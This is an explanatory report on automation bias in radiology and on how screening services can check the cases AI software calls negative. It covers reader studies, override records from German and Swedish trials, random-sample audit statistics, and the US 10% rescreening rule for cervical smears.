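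Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, provide a rough check on the calculation. Three Swedish radiologists shared the double reading of 758 mammograms, half with cancer, first without AI and six weeks later with Lunit's software. The software alone missed 31% of the cancers. At that miss rate, the formula predicts that sensitivity would fall by about three points, but it fell by six, from 81% to 75%. With the software, the radiologists found 16 cancers they had missed without it, but missed 39 they had found. Specificity rose from 67% to 86%.

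In that study, the two readers of each mammogram changed from positive to negative 168 times in total and from negative to positive six times. In 57 of the 168 changes to negative, the woman had cancer. Such changes were more common where the signs of cancer were subtle. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues conclude that the output moved the radiologists' sensitivity and specificity towards the software's. This study also had a fixed order, so part of the change could have another cause.

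A gain on some cases can hide a loss on others. *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed a trial in which 50 professionals read 180 cases with and without computer marks, in random order. The original analysis had found no significant average effect. The reanalysis found that the 44 readers who were worst at telling cancers from normal cases gained 1.6 percentage points of sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers, most of which the program had marked. The six best readers lost 14.5 points on the 15 harder ones. Six is a small group, and the researchers chose the groups after seeing the data. But good readers plausibly have the most to lose on hard cases, since they find more of them unaided.

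A published study of AI-assisted reading will therefore usually be too optimistic about negatives. Its overall result includes the help readers get from correct marks, and negatives have no correct marks. In the NHS silent trial of chest X-rays, experts found 31 clinically significant misses. If a reader could find 71% of them without knowing the software's verdict and 39% after seeing it, seeing the verdict would reduce the number found from 22 to 12. The two percentages come from mammograms and may be quite different for chest X-rays, but better performance on flagged items could not recover any of the cases lost this way.

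### Reading before seeing the output

The usual advice is to have people form their own opinion before they see the machine's report. Pesapane calls this the cheapest protection available. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) cites laboratory work in which people found the most cancers when they read the mammogram before seeing the computer's marks.

The results with radiologists are less encouraging. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 study by Pesapane and colleagues in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms with AI suggestions. The researchers had secretly changed 30% of the suggested categories by one step. When the radiologists saw a wrong suggestion before deciding, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). When they saw it afterwards, they switched from a correct first answer to the wrong suggestion in 61 of 180 (33.9%). The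 two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but reading the mammogram first did not prevent the problem.

Two other studies also suggest that reading first gives limited protection. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-rays before they received feedback from the AI. Their accuracy then rose by 13.4 percentage points where the AI was right and fell by 4.8 where it was wrong, or by 9.6 among students. Alberdi and colleagues also told their readers to examine the films as usual before looking at the computer's marks, but the marks were on a printout that the readers could presumably look at whenever they liked.

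Asking for a reader's first opinion protects a finding only if the reader cannot later drop it unnoticed. The system can require an answer before it reveals the automated output, save that answer, and send any finding in it to a second person even if the first reader later changes their mind. It should also save how confident the reader was. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, when trainee radiologists changed only their confidence after seeing the AI's output, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own judgement.

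People who check negatives do not need to see the machine's output, because it is the same for every item and cannot help them find anything. The Swedish radiologists had lower specificity when they read without AI, so withholding the output will probably produce more false alarms, which a second reader will have to deal with.

Hiding the machine's label works only if readers can't guess it, and anyone who receives a folder of "AI negatives" knows the label on every item. A better arrangement is to mix negatives with flagged items in one list and show both in the same format. This adds little work if the same staff have to read the flagged items anyway, and it makes findings less rare in the list. The benefit of a mixed list is an inference from these experiments, so a service that adopts one should measure whether its readers find more.

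### Saying nothing instead of "normal"

Even if readers have to see the machine's alerts, the display can show no message for the other items. Patterson and Kunar tested this in four experiments with 152 volunteers, none of them medical experts. Each person searched 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a cancer the researchers had inserted. A simulated program flagged 20 of the cancers and 90 of the 270 normal images. Its messages appeared beside the mammogram, so they did not cover or point to any part of the breast.

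| Experiment | Message on flagged images | Message on the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Cancer Present" | none |
| 2 | "Cancer Likely" | none |
| 3 | "Cancer Present" | "Cancer Absent" |
| 4 | "Cancer Likely" | "Cancer Not Likely" |

People missed more cancers when every image had a message than when only the flagged ones did (p = 0.007). The gap between misses on unflagged and flagged cancers was also wider (p < 0.001), as one would expect if an explicit all-clear discouraged people from searching. The first experiment, which used definite alerts and showed no message on other images, had the fewest misses overall. False alarms did not differ detectably. The paper charts the miss rates but gives no percentages. The extra messages accounted for only about 5% of the variation in misses that other factors didn't explain.

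Hedged wording did not help. The gap in miss rates between unflagged and flagged cancers was smaller with "likely" than with "present", but in the second experiment people missed a larger share of the cancers labelled "Cancer Likely" than of those with no message. Patterson and Kunar could not explain why. Their results give no clear reason to prefer "not likely" to "absent" when labelling a negative.

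The volunteers saw one image at a time, and cancers were much more common than in real screening. No group worked without the program, so the experiments cannot show whether a program that displays nothing when it finds nothing is as safe as no program. It probably isn't, because people who know that the program flags suspicious images can infer that it found nothing suspicious in an unflagged one. Still, turning off a line such as "no abnormality detected", or a low risk score, takes almost no effort, and the evidence so far favours doing so. Dratsch's suggestion, reported by RSNA, that systems display their confidence needs some caution for the same reason, since high confidence in a wrong all-clear could make it more persuasive.

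### Heatmaps

A heatmap colours the parts of an image that most influenced the software's output. In the study by Pesapane and colleagues, the radiologists read the same mammograms a third time with heatmaps beside the suggestions. The share of wrong suggestions that they followed fell sharply:

| Wrong suggestions followed | AI alone | AI with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown first, all readers | 36.1% | 17.8% |
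| Suggestion shown after own reading, all readers | 33.9% | 17.2% |
| Suggestion shown first, junior readers | 41.7% | 20.0% |

The junior readers' improvement, from 25 of 60 readings to 12, comes from only two people. The heatmaps always came in the last round, at least a month after the previous one, when everyone was seeing the mammograms for the third time, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. AuntMinnieEurope also points out that half of the mammograms showed cancer and that the rate of wrong suggestions was far higher than in a real system.

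The researchers created the errors by changing the suggested category after the software had produced it, which raises a further doubt. If they left the heatmap as it was, it still showed what the software had originally found and could have alerted readers to the change. In a real miss, the software is unlikely to highlight a tumour it has failed to recognise. The heatmap might be blank or point to something harmless, and either could further reassure the reader. Pesapane warns that heatmaps show where the software looked but not why, and can make a wrong assessment more convincing. A service that checks negatives should not rely on heatmaps until somebody has tested them on real misses.

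### Training, staffing and accountability

Researchers recommend training more often than any other remedy, but these studies did not test it. Long experience is evidently not enough, given the NHS readers' results. Warnings have mixed support in the laboratory work that Patterson and Kunar cite. People relied less on a program after hearing that it was less accurate, but its marks affected them even when researchers had told them to ignore the marks.

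A supervisor giving such a warning would do better to tell readers what share of real findings the machine misses, and to show them examples of those misses. In the NHS silent trial, one negative in 400 contained a significant miss, but quoting that figure may persuade readers that there is little point in looking. Recording every disagreement with the software, as Pesapane suggests, would supply local examples over time, at least of the misses that somebody noticed.

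For mammography, Patterson and Kunar advise against a proposal to have experienced readers verify a program's positive results while less experienced staff consider its negatives. They argue that less experienced readers may depend more on the program and so miss more of the cancers it fails to flag. The studies by Dratsch and by Pesapane and colleagues support that concern, since junior readers followed wrong advice most often in both. If juniors do read negatives, there is all the more reason to hide the program's output from them.

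Dratsch and Gommers recommend making readers feel accountable for their own decisions, but neither tested it. Screening radiologists are already responsible for their reports and still miss cancers. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, but Pesapane argues that people cannot feel it happening to them. Accountability is likely to change behaviour only if readers later learn which cases they wrongly passed as normal. To tell them, the service needs a record of what each person decided before seeing the machine's output, and a way to discover findings that both the person and the machine missed.

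## Overriding the machine, and what override rates show

An override is any decision by a person that contradicts the system's output, whether by reporting a finding the system missed or by dismissing a flag. Before readers start checking negatives, the service has to decide who may override the system when a reader finds something, whether a second person must agree, what staff record, and whether readers later find out if they were right.

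### Who decides, and what they write down

In German breast screening, either of the two radiologists who read a mammogram can send it to a consensus conference, but neither can recall the woman on their own authority. Both readers and a head radiologist, sometimes with other colleagues, decide together whether to recall her. Requiring a group decision is reasonable when most doubts turn out to be false alarms. A study by Nuala Healy and colleagues, described in AuntMinnie's *Should U.S. radiologists double read mammograms?*, found that consensus review reduced recalls without affecting cancer detection.

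Groups also discard correct suspicions. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* examined interval cancers in a Swiss screening programme from 2010 to 2019. In 26.1% of these cases, radiologists had noticed an abnormality at the previous screening and discussed it in a consensus conference. Usually only about 10% of examinations are discussed in one. The radiologists had investigated roughly half of these women further without finding cancer and dismissed the suspicion in the rest. The abnormality may not always have been the later tumour, but a service can check this only if it has kept a record.

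The rule for sending cases to review also determines how much extra work the software creates. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) compared two London centres. One sent a mammogram to arbitration only when its two readers disagreed, and the other did so whenever either reader wanted a recall. Replacing the second reader with Google's software raised the number of arbitrations by 142% at the first centre and by 22% at the second.

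The GEMINI study in Aberdeen used an unusually detailed procedure to recheck mammograms that the software had flagged and two readers had cleared. The researchers told the senior readers to recall women with subtle possible signs of cancer, as well as those with plainly suspicious findings. A team member timed each review with a stopwatch, and the study recorded a reason for each dismissal. De Vries and colleagues report that 53.6% of the 1,290 dismissals were made because little had changed since the woman's previous mammogram, and another 30.2% because the marked area looked benign.

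A service that records reasons can later work out which are most often wrong. It should also record where each suspicious area was. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) describes a woman whose mammogram received the software's highest score because of a spot in her right breast, but whose cancer was in the left. If the record had contained only "flagged" and "cancer", the software would have appeared to have found the cancer. The service should record the software version too, since an update can change what the software misses.

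### Overriding a "normal" tag in German screening

The PRAIM study, published in 2025 as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, recorded the results of such overrides in routine practice. It covered 461,818 women at 12 German sites. Some of the researchers were affiliated with Vara, which makes the software.

The software tagged the least suspicious examinations as normal, but radiologists still read them all. The AI group included 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two readers submitted the report through Vara's viewer. In this group, the software tagged 154,891 examinations (59.4%) as normal. Readers sent 8,032 of these to consensus conferences, which recalled 1,905 women. Of the women recalled, 82 had a biopsy and 20 had cancer, or about one cancer per 95 recalls.

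Those overrides produced a sixth of the AI group's recalls and about 1% of its cancers. At the mean time of 39 seconds, reading every normal-tagged examination twice would take about 3,360 hours, or 168 hours per cancer found by override, not counting the conferences and further tests.

But if nobody had read the normal-tagged examinations, 20 women with cancer would have received a normal result. The researchers modelled this arrangement and estimated that screening would still have found 16.7% more cancers in the AI group than in the control group, compared with 17.6% more when radiologists read everything. Recalls would have been 15.0% lower than in the control group, instead of 2.5% lower. A screening programme could reasonably prefer either arrangement, depending on how it weighs 20 cancers against 1,885 unnecessary recalls.

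### Why the AI group had more normal-tagged scans

Radiologists could see the normal tags in the worklist before choosing which viewer to use for each examination. Some read all the normal-tagged examinations in Vara's viewer, which could present them one after another for faster reading, and then switched to their usual software for the rest. The usual software often had better zoom tools. Everyone's marks were also easier to display in a consensus conference if all the readers had used the same program.

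As a result, normal-tagged examinations made up 59.4% of the AI group but only 53.3% of the control group, so cancer was probably more common in the control group. The researchers call this reading-behaviour bias. They corrected their main results by weighting the examinations so that the two groups matched on the software's tag and on which readers took part. The raw recall rate was higher in the AI group (44.5 per 1,000 women, compared with 38.4 in the control group), but after weighting it was slightly lower (37.4 compared with 38.3).

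The override counts have no such correction. Readers sent normal-tagged examinations to consensus in 3.1% of the whole AI group and 2.7% of the control group, which makes the AI group look readier to override. But it also had more tags to override. Dividing by the number of normal-tagged examinations nearly removes the difference:

| Per 10,000 examinations tagged normal | AI group | Control group |
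|---|---|---|
| Sent to consensus | 519 | 509 |
| Women recalled | 123 | 108 |
| Biopsies | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| Cancers found | 1.3 | 2.3 |

Both groups of readers raised doubts about almost the same share, but the control readers, who may not have seen the tags, found nearly twice as many cancers. Automation bias could explain this if readers who saw the tags looked less carefully but still raised doubts about harmless findings.

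The choice of viewer could also explain the gap. A radiologist who noticed something odd in an examination tagged normal had reason to open it in the software with the better zoom, which would have moved cancers into the control group. The groups also contained different pairs of readers. With only 45 cancers in total, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 20.

The yield of one cancer per 95 recalls is uncertain for the same reasons. It was one per 46 in the control group and one per 68 in the two groups combined. Only a trial that randomly hides the tag from some readers could measure how much seeing it affects the number of cancers they find.

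### The safety net and the alerts that readers declined

If a radiologist called a mammogram normal but Vara's software had rated it among the most suspicious 1.5%, the software also showed an alert with the suspicious area marked. The radiologist then had to accept or reject the suggestion. Vara calls this feature the safety net.

In the AI group, readers saw the alert 2,233 times and accepted it 1,077 times. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or one cancer per 2.7 recalls. Overrides of the normal tag found far fewer cancers per recall, but this is weak evidence about whose judgement was better. Cancers are common among the mammograms that the software rates most suspicious and extremely rare among those it tags as normal, so the rates were bound to differ.

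The PRAIM paper states that radiologists would have missed the 204 cancers without the alerts. This may slightly overstate the alerts' benefit, because each alert depended on one reader's answer, and the other reader might have sent some of these cases to consensus anyway. Sixty-one of the cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts, and some of those would never have caused harm.

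Readers declined the other 1,156 alerts, and the study does not report how many of those women had cancer. If one in 50 did, that would be 23 cancers, more than the readers found by overriding normal tags. The researchers plan to examine these cases after two to three years of follow-up.

Warren and colleagues did have long-term outcomes, because they used old mammograms with 39 months of follow-up. In their experiment, pairs of readers overruled about 2,400 of the software's recall decisions. The readers were right in 2,307 cases, but in the other 93 (3.9%) the women had cancer. The original screening had detected 13 of these cancers, 28 were interval cancers, and the next screening, three years later, found the other 52.

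At the same rate, the 1,156 declined alerts in PRAIM would include about 45 cancers. The real number could be higher, since Vara's alerts covered only the most suspicious examinations, or lower, since the 93 include tumours that may have been barely visible at the time. In 36 of the 84 cases where Warren and colleagues knew the tumour's location, the software had marked other places but not the tumour.

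The readers were right 96% of the time when they overruled the software, but they lost most of its potential for early detection. Either the first human reader or the software had flagged 32.4% of the interval cancers before arbitration. Arbitration reduced this to 8.8%, close to the 5.9% for two human readers. A service that tracked only how often its readers were right to dismiss a flag would not have detected this loss.

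Earlier mammograms may have contributed. They were available for 75% of the 93 cases but only about half of all the cases that went to arbitration with the software as second reader. The software did not analyse them, so readers could often justifiably discount a flag on something that had looked the same three years before. But a slow-growing cancer may also look much the same, so dismissals for "no change since last time", the most common reason in GEMINI, are worth checking when outcomes arrive.

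Warren and colleagues suggest that telling readers about outcomes could help them learn when to trust the software. However, tests usually reveal a false alarm within two weeks, while a wrongly dismissed cancer may take years to emerge. The readers who overrode normal tags in PRAIM could have learned of 1,885 false alarms long before anyone knew which cancers they had missed. As in the laboratory experiments on rare targets, such feedback could make readers stricter about what they treat as suspicious. A service can partly correct this imbalance by tracing every dismissed suspicion and sending the outcome to the people who dismissed it, even years later.

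### Whether it matters who raised the suspicion

In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial, two radiologists and Lunit's software independently read mammograms from 54,991 women. If any of the three flagged an examination, radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, compared what happened according to who had flagged it:

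| Flagged by | Examinations discussed | Women recalled | Cancers | Cancers per 100 recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4 |
| Software only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22 |
| Two radiologists only | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5 |
| Software and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34 |

The panels were three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by one radiologist as a woman flagged only by the software. Yet among the women they recalled, cancer was more than six times as common in those flagged only by the software. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the researchers think radiologists may rely more on a colleague than on the software, and that the trial may therefore understate the software's benefit. They acknowledge that the signs in the software's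 cases may instead have been less obvious to a person.

The yield among recalled women also cannot show whether the panels dismissed too many of the software's flags. If most of the flags marked obviously harmless features and a few marked alarming ones, a panel that treated every source alike would recall few of the flagged women and find cancer in many of those it recalled. The researchers could show that the panels were too strict with the software only by finding more cancers among the 1,800 dismissed cases flagged only by the software than among the 1,595 dismissed cases flagged by one radiologist. They plan to look at interval cancers once enough time has passed.

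A German panel was much more willing to recall women flagged only by the software. Lehnen and colleagues added Transpara as a third reader for 15,356 women. Subtracting the results of double reading from the total leaves 861 examinations that only the software flagged. The panel recalled 149 of these women (17%), and ten had cancer. That is one cancer per 86 flags, compared with one per 99 in Sweden, even though the German panel recalled nearly four times the share of flagged women. The studies used different software and screened different populations, but the comparison gives some reason to doubt that the Swedish panels were discarding many detectable cancers.

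Both studies also provide yields for overriding negatives, from the women whom panels recalled although the software had not flagged them:

| Study | Share of examinations the software called negative | Recalls against the software | Cancers | Recalls per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM, AI group | 59% | 1,905 | 20 | 95 |
| ScreenTrustCAD | 95% | 623 | 18 | 35 |
| Lehnen and colleagues | 92% | 414 | 13 | 32 |

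PRAIM's yield was lower largely because its normal tag covered only the least suspicious examinations. In the other two studies, every examination below the threshold for a flag counted as negative, which left more cancers to find among the negatives. A service should check what share of items each system labels negative before comparing its own yield with a published one.

Counting cancers without considering how dangerous they are can also undervalue overrides. The 13 cancers that Transpara missed in Germany included four triple-negative tumours, an aggressive type, and human readers detected all four. The nine invasive cancers that only the software found were all of a type that usually grows slowly. These numbers are small, but Kelly and colleagues report a similar result from their NHS simulation. When software replaced one reader, it led to 40 missed cancers that two human readers had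 detected, 35 of them high-risk.

### What a low override rate can mean

If readers override few negatives, the system may be good, or the readers may be inattentive. The rate itself cannot distinguish the two, because it consists almost entirely of false alarms. Let *f* be the false omission rate, *r* the share of misses that readers catch, and *a* the share of correct negatives that they wrongly report. Then:

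override rate = *f* × *r* + (1 − *f*) × *a*

When misses are rare, catching them adds almost nothing to the override rate. Readers in PRAIM's AI group sent 5.2% of normal-tagged examinations to consensus, and the 20 cancers they caught account for about 0.013 percentage points of that. If the readers had missed all 20, the override rate would still have rounded to 5.2%. A target for the override rate would not help either, since readers could meet it by querying more harmless findings.

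In this invented example, the readers at each of three sites check 20,000 negatives and override 200, a rate of 1%. Sites A and B use the same system, and site C uses a better one.

| | Site A | Site B | Site C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Misses among the negatives | 50 | 50 | 14 |
| Misses caught | 35 | 10 | 10 |
| Overrides per miss caught | 6 | 20 | 20 |
| Misses left | 15 | 40 | 4 |
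| Share of misses caught | 70% | 20% | 71% |

Sites A and B have the same override rate, but B leaves 25 more misses undiscovered. Their yield, the number of misses caught per override, differs, but a site can calculate it only if it investigates its overrides and records the outcomes. B and C have the same yield, one miss per 20 overrides, because B's readers overlook most of the misses and C has few to find. A manager at either site would see only the override rate, the misses caught and the yield.

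Testing readers on cases the system is known to have got wrong would show how the three sites differ. If each site mixed 20 such cases into its ordinary reading, readers at A and C would find about 14, and readers at B about four. The cases have to be as hard as real misses, or all three sites will look better than they are.

Yield is also a poor measure of individual readers. In PRAIM's AI group, 110 radiologists found only 20 cancers by overriding the normal tag. Even if both readers of each mammogram get credit, at least 70 of the radiologists found none of these cancers, and most of them may have done nothing wrong.

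Reading time is easier to collect but ambiguous. In PRAIM, the median was 16 seconds for examinations tagged normal, 30 seconds for those with no tag or alert, and 99 seconds for safety-net cases. Readers may have spent less time on examinations tagged normal because the mammograms were easy, because they relied on the tag, or both. Reading times from the control group might have helped to distinguish these explanations, but the researchers could not measure them.

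GEMINI's timings show why a quick decision isn't necessarily a careless one:

| Time spent on the review | Examinations | Women recalled | Cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 seconds | 848 | 7 (0.8%) | 3 |
| 30 to 60 seconds | 357 | 19 (5.3%) | 4 |
| 1 to 2 minutes | 114 | 19 (16.7%) | 2 |
| 2 to 5 minutes | 16 | 5 (31.3%) | 2 |
| Not recorded | 10 | 5 (50%) | 0 |

Longer reviews ended in recall more often, probably because readers spent more time on cases that worried them, but three of the 11 cancers came from reviews of 30 seconds or less. A minimum reading time would therefore be a crude rule, and staff could satisfy it by leaving the image open. Reading times are more useful for deciding which readers to investigate, such as one who closes many items too quickly to have looked at every image, or who spends as long on an obviously normal case as on a difficult one. The next step would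 be to test that reader on known misses.

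## Auditing the negatives by random sample

Override records contain only the misses that somebody noticed. To estimate how many went unnoticed, a service can take an audit sample, in which a person reads negatives drawn at random, whether or not anyone doubts them.

### The procedure

1. Define the pile. Write down the period, the type of item, the software version and the threshold. A sample from before an update is a poor guide to the negatives after it. Items that the software failed to score belong in a separate pile.
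2. Fix the miss rate that would be unacceptable, along with the definition of a miss.
3. Draw at random. Number every negative and let a random number generator choose. The first 300 of the month are not a random sample, and neither are the 300 that are easiest to open. If a chosen item won't open, record it as unread instead of replacing it.
4. Have people read the sample without the machine's score, preferably mixed with flagged items so that they cannot guess it.
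5. Compute an interval for the miss rate, not just a single figure.
6. Decide by a rule written before anyone read the first item.

The last step prevents a common mistake. Suppose a manager audits 300 negatives every month and 1% of all negatives are misses. A month's sample will contain no misses about 5% of the time, so over a year there is a 45% chance of at least one month with none. A manager who can stop at the first such month, or choose which month to report, will often make the system look better than it is. Pooling all 12 months avoids this and gives a more precise estimate of the miss rate, provided that the software, the threshold and the mix of items have stayed the same.

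### The rule of three

When an audit finds no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate follows from a short calculation. Let *p* be the true share of misses among the negatives (the false omission rate). One randomly drawn negative has a chance of 1 − *p* of being correct, so the chance that *n* of them include no miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

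(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If a random sample of 300 negatives contains no misses, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 1%. In a million negatives, there could therefore be as many as 10,000 misses, though there may be far fewer, or none. The bound depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the total number of negatives, unless the sample is a large part of that total. Finding no misses in 300 of 20,000 negatives gives the same 1% bound, or 200 misses.

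A bound of 1% may also be higher than the prevalence. In the AITIC trial of breast screening, about 8.1 women in 1,000 had a known cancer. A program that cleared examinations at random would leave cancers in its negatives at the same rate, and a sample of 300 negatives would contain none about 9% of the time. Finding no cancers in such a sample is therefore weak evidence that a program does better than chance.

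The known miss rate in AITIC's unread pile was much lower, at 0.55 per 1,000. At that rate, 1,000 negatives have only a 42% chance of containing any miss at all:

1 − (1 − 0.00055)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.42

An auditor would need to sample about 5,400 negatives for a 95% chance of including at least one miss. Even then, the sample would give only a rough estimate of the miss rate. It would contain three misses on average, and three in 5,400 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 8,700 to about one in 620.

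### Intervals when the audit finds misses

The exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, extends the same reasoning to any number of misses. If an audit finds *x* misses in *n* items, the upper end of the 95% interval is the rate at which *x* or fewer misses would occur only 2.5% of the time. It is the value of *p* that solves:

Σ (from *i* = 0 to *x*) C(*n*, *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.025

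C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* items from *n*. The lower end is the miss rate at which 2.5% of samples of *n* would contain *x* or more misses, or zero if the audit found none. In a spreadsheet, the upper end is BETA.INV(0.975, *x*+1, *n*−*x*) and the lower end is BETA.INV(0.025, *x*, *n*−*x*+1).

When misses are rare, dividing the numbers below by *n* gives nearly the same answer. The middle column puts all of the 5% risk of error on one side, as the rule of three does, and suits someone who only wants to know how high the miss rate could be.

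| Misses found | 95% upper bound, × 1/*n* | 95% interval, × 1/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 0.24 to 7.2 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 0.62 to 8.8 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 1.6 to 11.7 |
| 10 | 17.0 | 4.8 to 18.4 |

### Choosing the sample size and the decision rule

Suppose a service has decided that one miss per 1,000 negatives would be unacceptable. The smallest sample that can show a lower rate with 95% confidence is 2,995 items with no misses. But a system can be well below the limit and still fail that test, because a single miss is enough to fail it. Allowing a few misses makes the test fairer to good systems but requires more reading:

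| Misses allowed | Items to read | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 5,000 | Chance of passing if it is 1 in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 55% | 22% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 75% | 31% |
| 2 | about 6,290 | 87% | 39% |
| 3 | about 7,750 | 93% | 46% |

A system whose true rate is half the limit will fail more than half the time under any of these plans. Anyone who expects a rate that close to the limit should plan a much larger audit or reconsider whether the limit is realistic.

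An audit that fails to show that a rate is acceptable has not shown that it is unacceptable. With 3,000 items and the same limit, the audit passes if it finds no misses. If the rate were exactly at the limit of one in 1,000, seven or more misses would occur only about 3% of the time, so finding seven is good evidence that the rate exceeds the limit. A result of one to six misses is inconclusive. The written rule should cover that case too, for instance by requiring people to keep reading all the negatives until a second sample, of a size fixed in advance, gives a clear result.

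### Why a fixed percentage is a poor rule

Many organisations audit a set percentage of negatives, often 10%. An organisation with 500 negatives then checks 50, and if it finds no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is still nearly 6%, so it has learned very little. One with 500,000 negatives checks 50,000, and if it finds no errors, the upper bound is 0.006%. It has read about 47,000 more items than it needed to show a rate below one in 1,000.

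Checking a fixed percentage of the negatives limits the number of misses that could remain. Each miss has a one-in-ten chance of landing in a 10% sample, so a sample would contain none of 28 misses about 5% of the time (0.9²⁸). A clean sample could therefore still leave roughly 28 misses, whether the pile holds 500 negatives or 500,000. That number might be trivial in the larger pile but would be alarming in the smaller one.

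Checking a random 10% sample can correct only about a tenth of the misses, because the rest fall outside the sample. Such an audit can measure the miss rate, but it is a poor way to catch errors, as American laboratories have found with cervical smears.

### The 10% rule for cervical smears

In a cervical smear, or Pap test, a clinician takes cells from the neck of the womb and a laboratory looks for abnormal ones. Cytotechnologists, who are trained to recognise such cells under a microscope, do much of the initial reading. According to *FDA Consumer* (1996), a slide holds 50,000 to 300,000 cells, of which as few as a dozen may be abnormal. People make these "nothing found" judgements, but checking them poses the same problem as checking automated ones.

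CAP Today, a magazine for pathologists, credits a 1987 *Wall Street Journal* article on laboratory errors in Pap testing with eventually leading to the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988. The law (*42 USC 263a*) calls for standards on random rescreening of negative smears, focused rescreening of high-risk groups, and review of a patient's earlier smears after an abnormal result. The *Los Angeles Times* (1990) reported that federal inspectors could find no records of rescreening at one company, although rescreening 10% of smears was already a legal requirement. Slides and reports from about 100,000 of the company's smears were also unavailable, and the company told the inspectors that someone had lost the key to the place where they were stored.

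The current federal regulation, 42 CFR 493.1274, requires laboratories to review at least 10% of the gynaecological cases that their cytotechnologists have called negative. A supervisor or an experienced cytotechnologist does the review, and the laboratory may not report the selected cases until it is complete. Staff must select the cases at random from the total caseload, and the selection must include patients with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer.

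Those two instructions are hard to reconcile. When New York proposed similar wording, one commenter told the state Department of Health that a selection that specifies high-risk patients is "haphazard" rather than random. Newer guidance has added to the high-risk group. CAP Today reports that under the College of American Pathologists' inspection checklist, the 10% should include negative smears from women who first tested positive for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes most cervical cancers.

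Including high-risk patients makes sense for catching errors, but the sample's miss rate then doesn't represent the rate among all the negatives. The CDC's *Regulatory Closure of Cervical Cytology Laboratories* (1997) states that only random rescreening can be used to calculate a laboratory's false-negative rate. A laboratory can check high-risk patients and still calculate this rate if it records which cases it drew at random and which it chose for their risk.

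In the same document's worked example, a laboratory finds 20 abnormal smears among 1,000, then rescreens all 980 negatives and finds five more. Its false-negative rate is 5/(5 + 20), or 20%, so its sensitivity is 80%. Its false omission rate is 5/980, or about 0.5%. The CDC recommends further investigation when the false-negative rate exceeds 20%.

With only the required 10%, the laboratory would rescreen 98 of those negatives. The sample would have a 59% chance of containing none of the five misses, in which case the estimated false-negative rate would be zero. If it contained one, the laboratory would scale that up to ten misses and estimate a rate of 33%. The laboratory could look perfect or bad enough to investigate from the same slides, depending on which ones it sampled. A larger laboratory would get a steadier figure, but the regulation also calls for using the 10% review to set each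 cytotechnologist's workload limit, and one person's negatives may contain very few misses.

Published rates also differ because researchers have calculated them in incompatible ways. In *False Negatives and False Negative Rates (FNRs)*, the CDC reports figures ranging from under 1% to 93%. Some studies divided misses by all negatives, which gives the false omission rate, and studies differed on whether to count borderline cells as misses.

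### How many missed smears the rule finds

*FDA Consumer* describes a study of more than 4,000 slides that cytotechnologists had called normal. Rescreening a random 10% detected about one in ten of the misses, as expected. Rescreening the 10% that the AutoPap 300 QC computer selected as most suspicious detected up to half. Selecting by suspicion caught more errors for the same reading time, but it cannot provide a miss rate for the full set of slides.

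In ordinary practice, a random 10% rescreen may find fewer than one in ten misses, because the person rescreening can also miss the abnormal cells. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* (Renshaw, Brimo and Auger, 2009) cites a trial in which rescreening detected only 30% of the missed smears, counting borderline changes, and none of those with more serious changes. If 30% is typical, a random 10% rescreen would find about 3% of all misses. Most American laboratories that measured their own sensitivity by rescreening reported figures well above 95%, whereas large blinded studies found about 80%, an error that a larger sample would not correct.

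British laboratories briefly rechecked every negative slide. *Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh screening programme, says that experts recommended a 60-second second look at every negative slide over a full review of 10%. At the fastest pace American rules allow, 100 slides in eight hours, a full review of ten slides takes 48 minutes. A one-minute look at all 100 takes about twice as long, but it catches more misses if it detects more than a tenth of those a full review would. At least two Welsh laboratories also included slides known to be positive, to test whether the quick look worked.

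The American rule also requires a laboratory that diagnoses cancer or a high-grade precancerous change to review all the patient's available negative smears from the previous five years. If it finds a significant error that affects her current care, it must notify her doctor and issue an amended report. This review can find misses that a random sample would almost never include. *FDA Consumer* reports that when researchers used PAPNET, another computer system, to re-examine old negatives from women with these diagnoses, they found abnormalities in about a third of the women. This figure is not a miss rate for all negatives, because the researchers chose slides from women who had later become ill.

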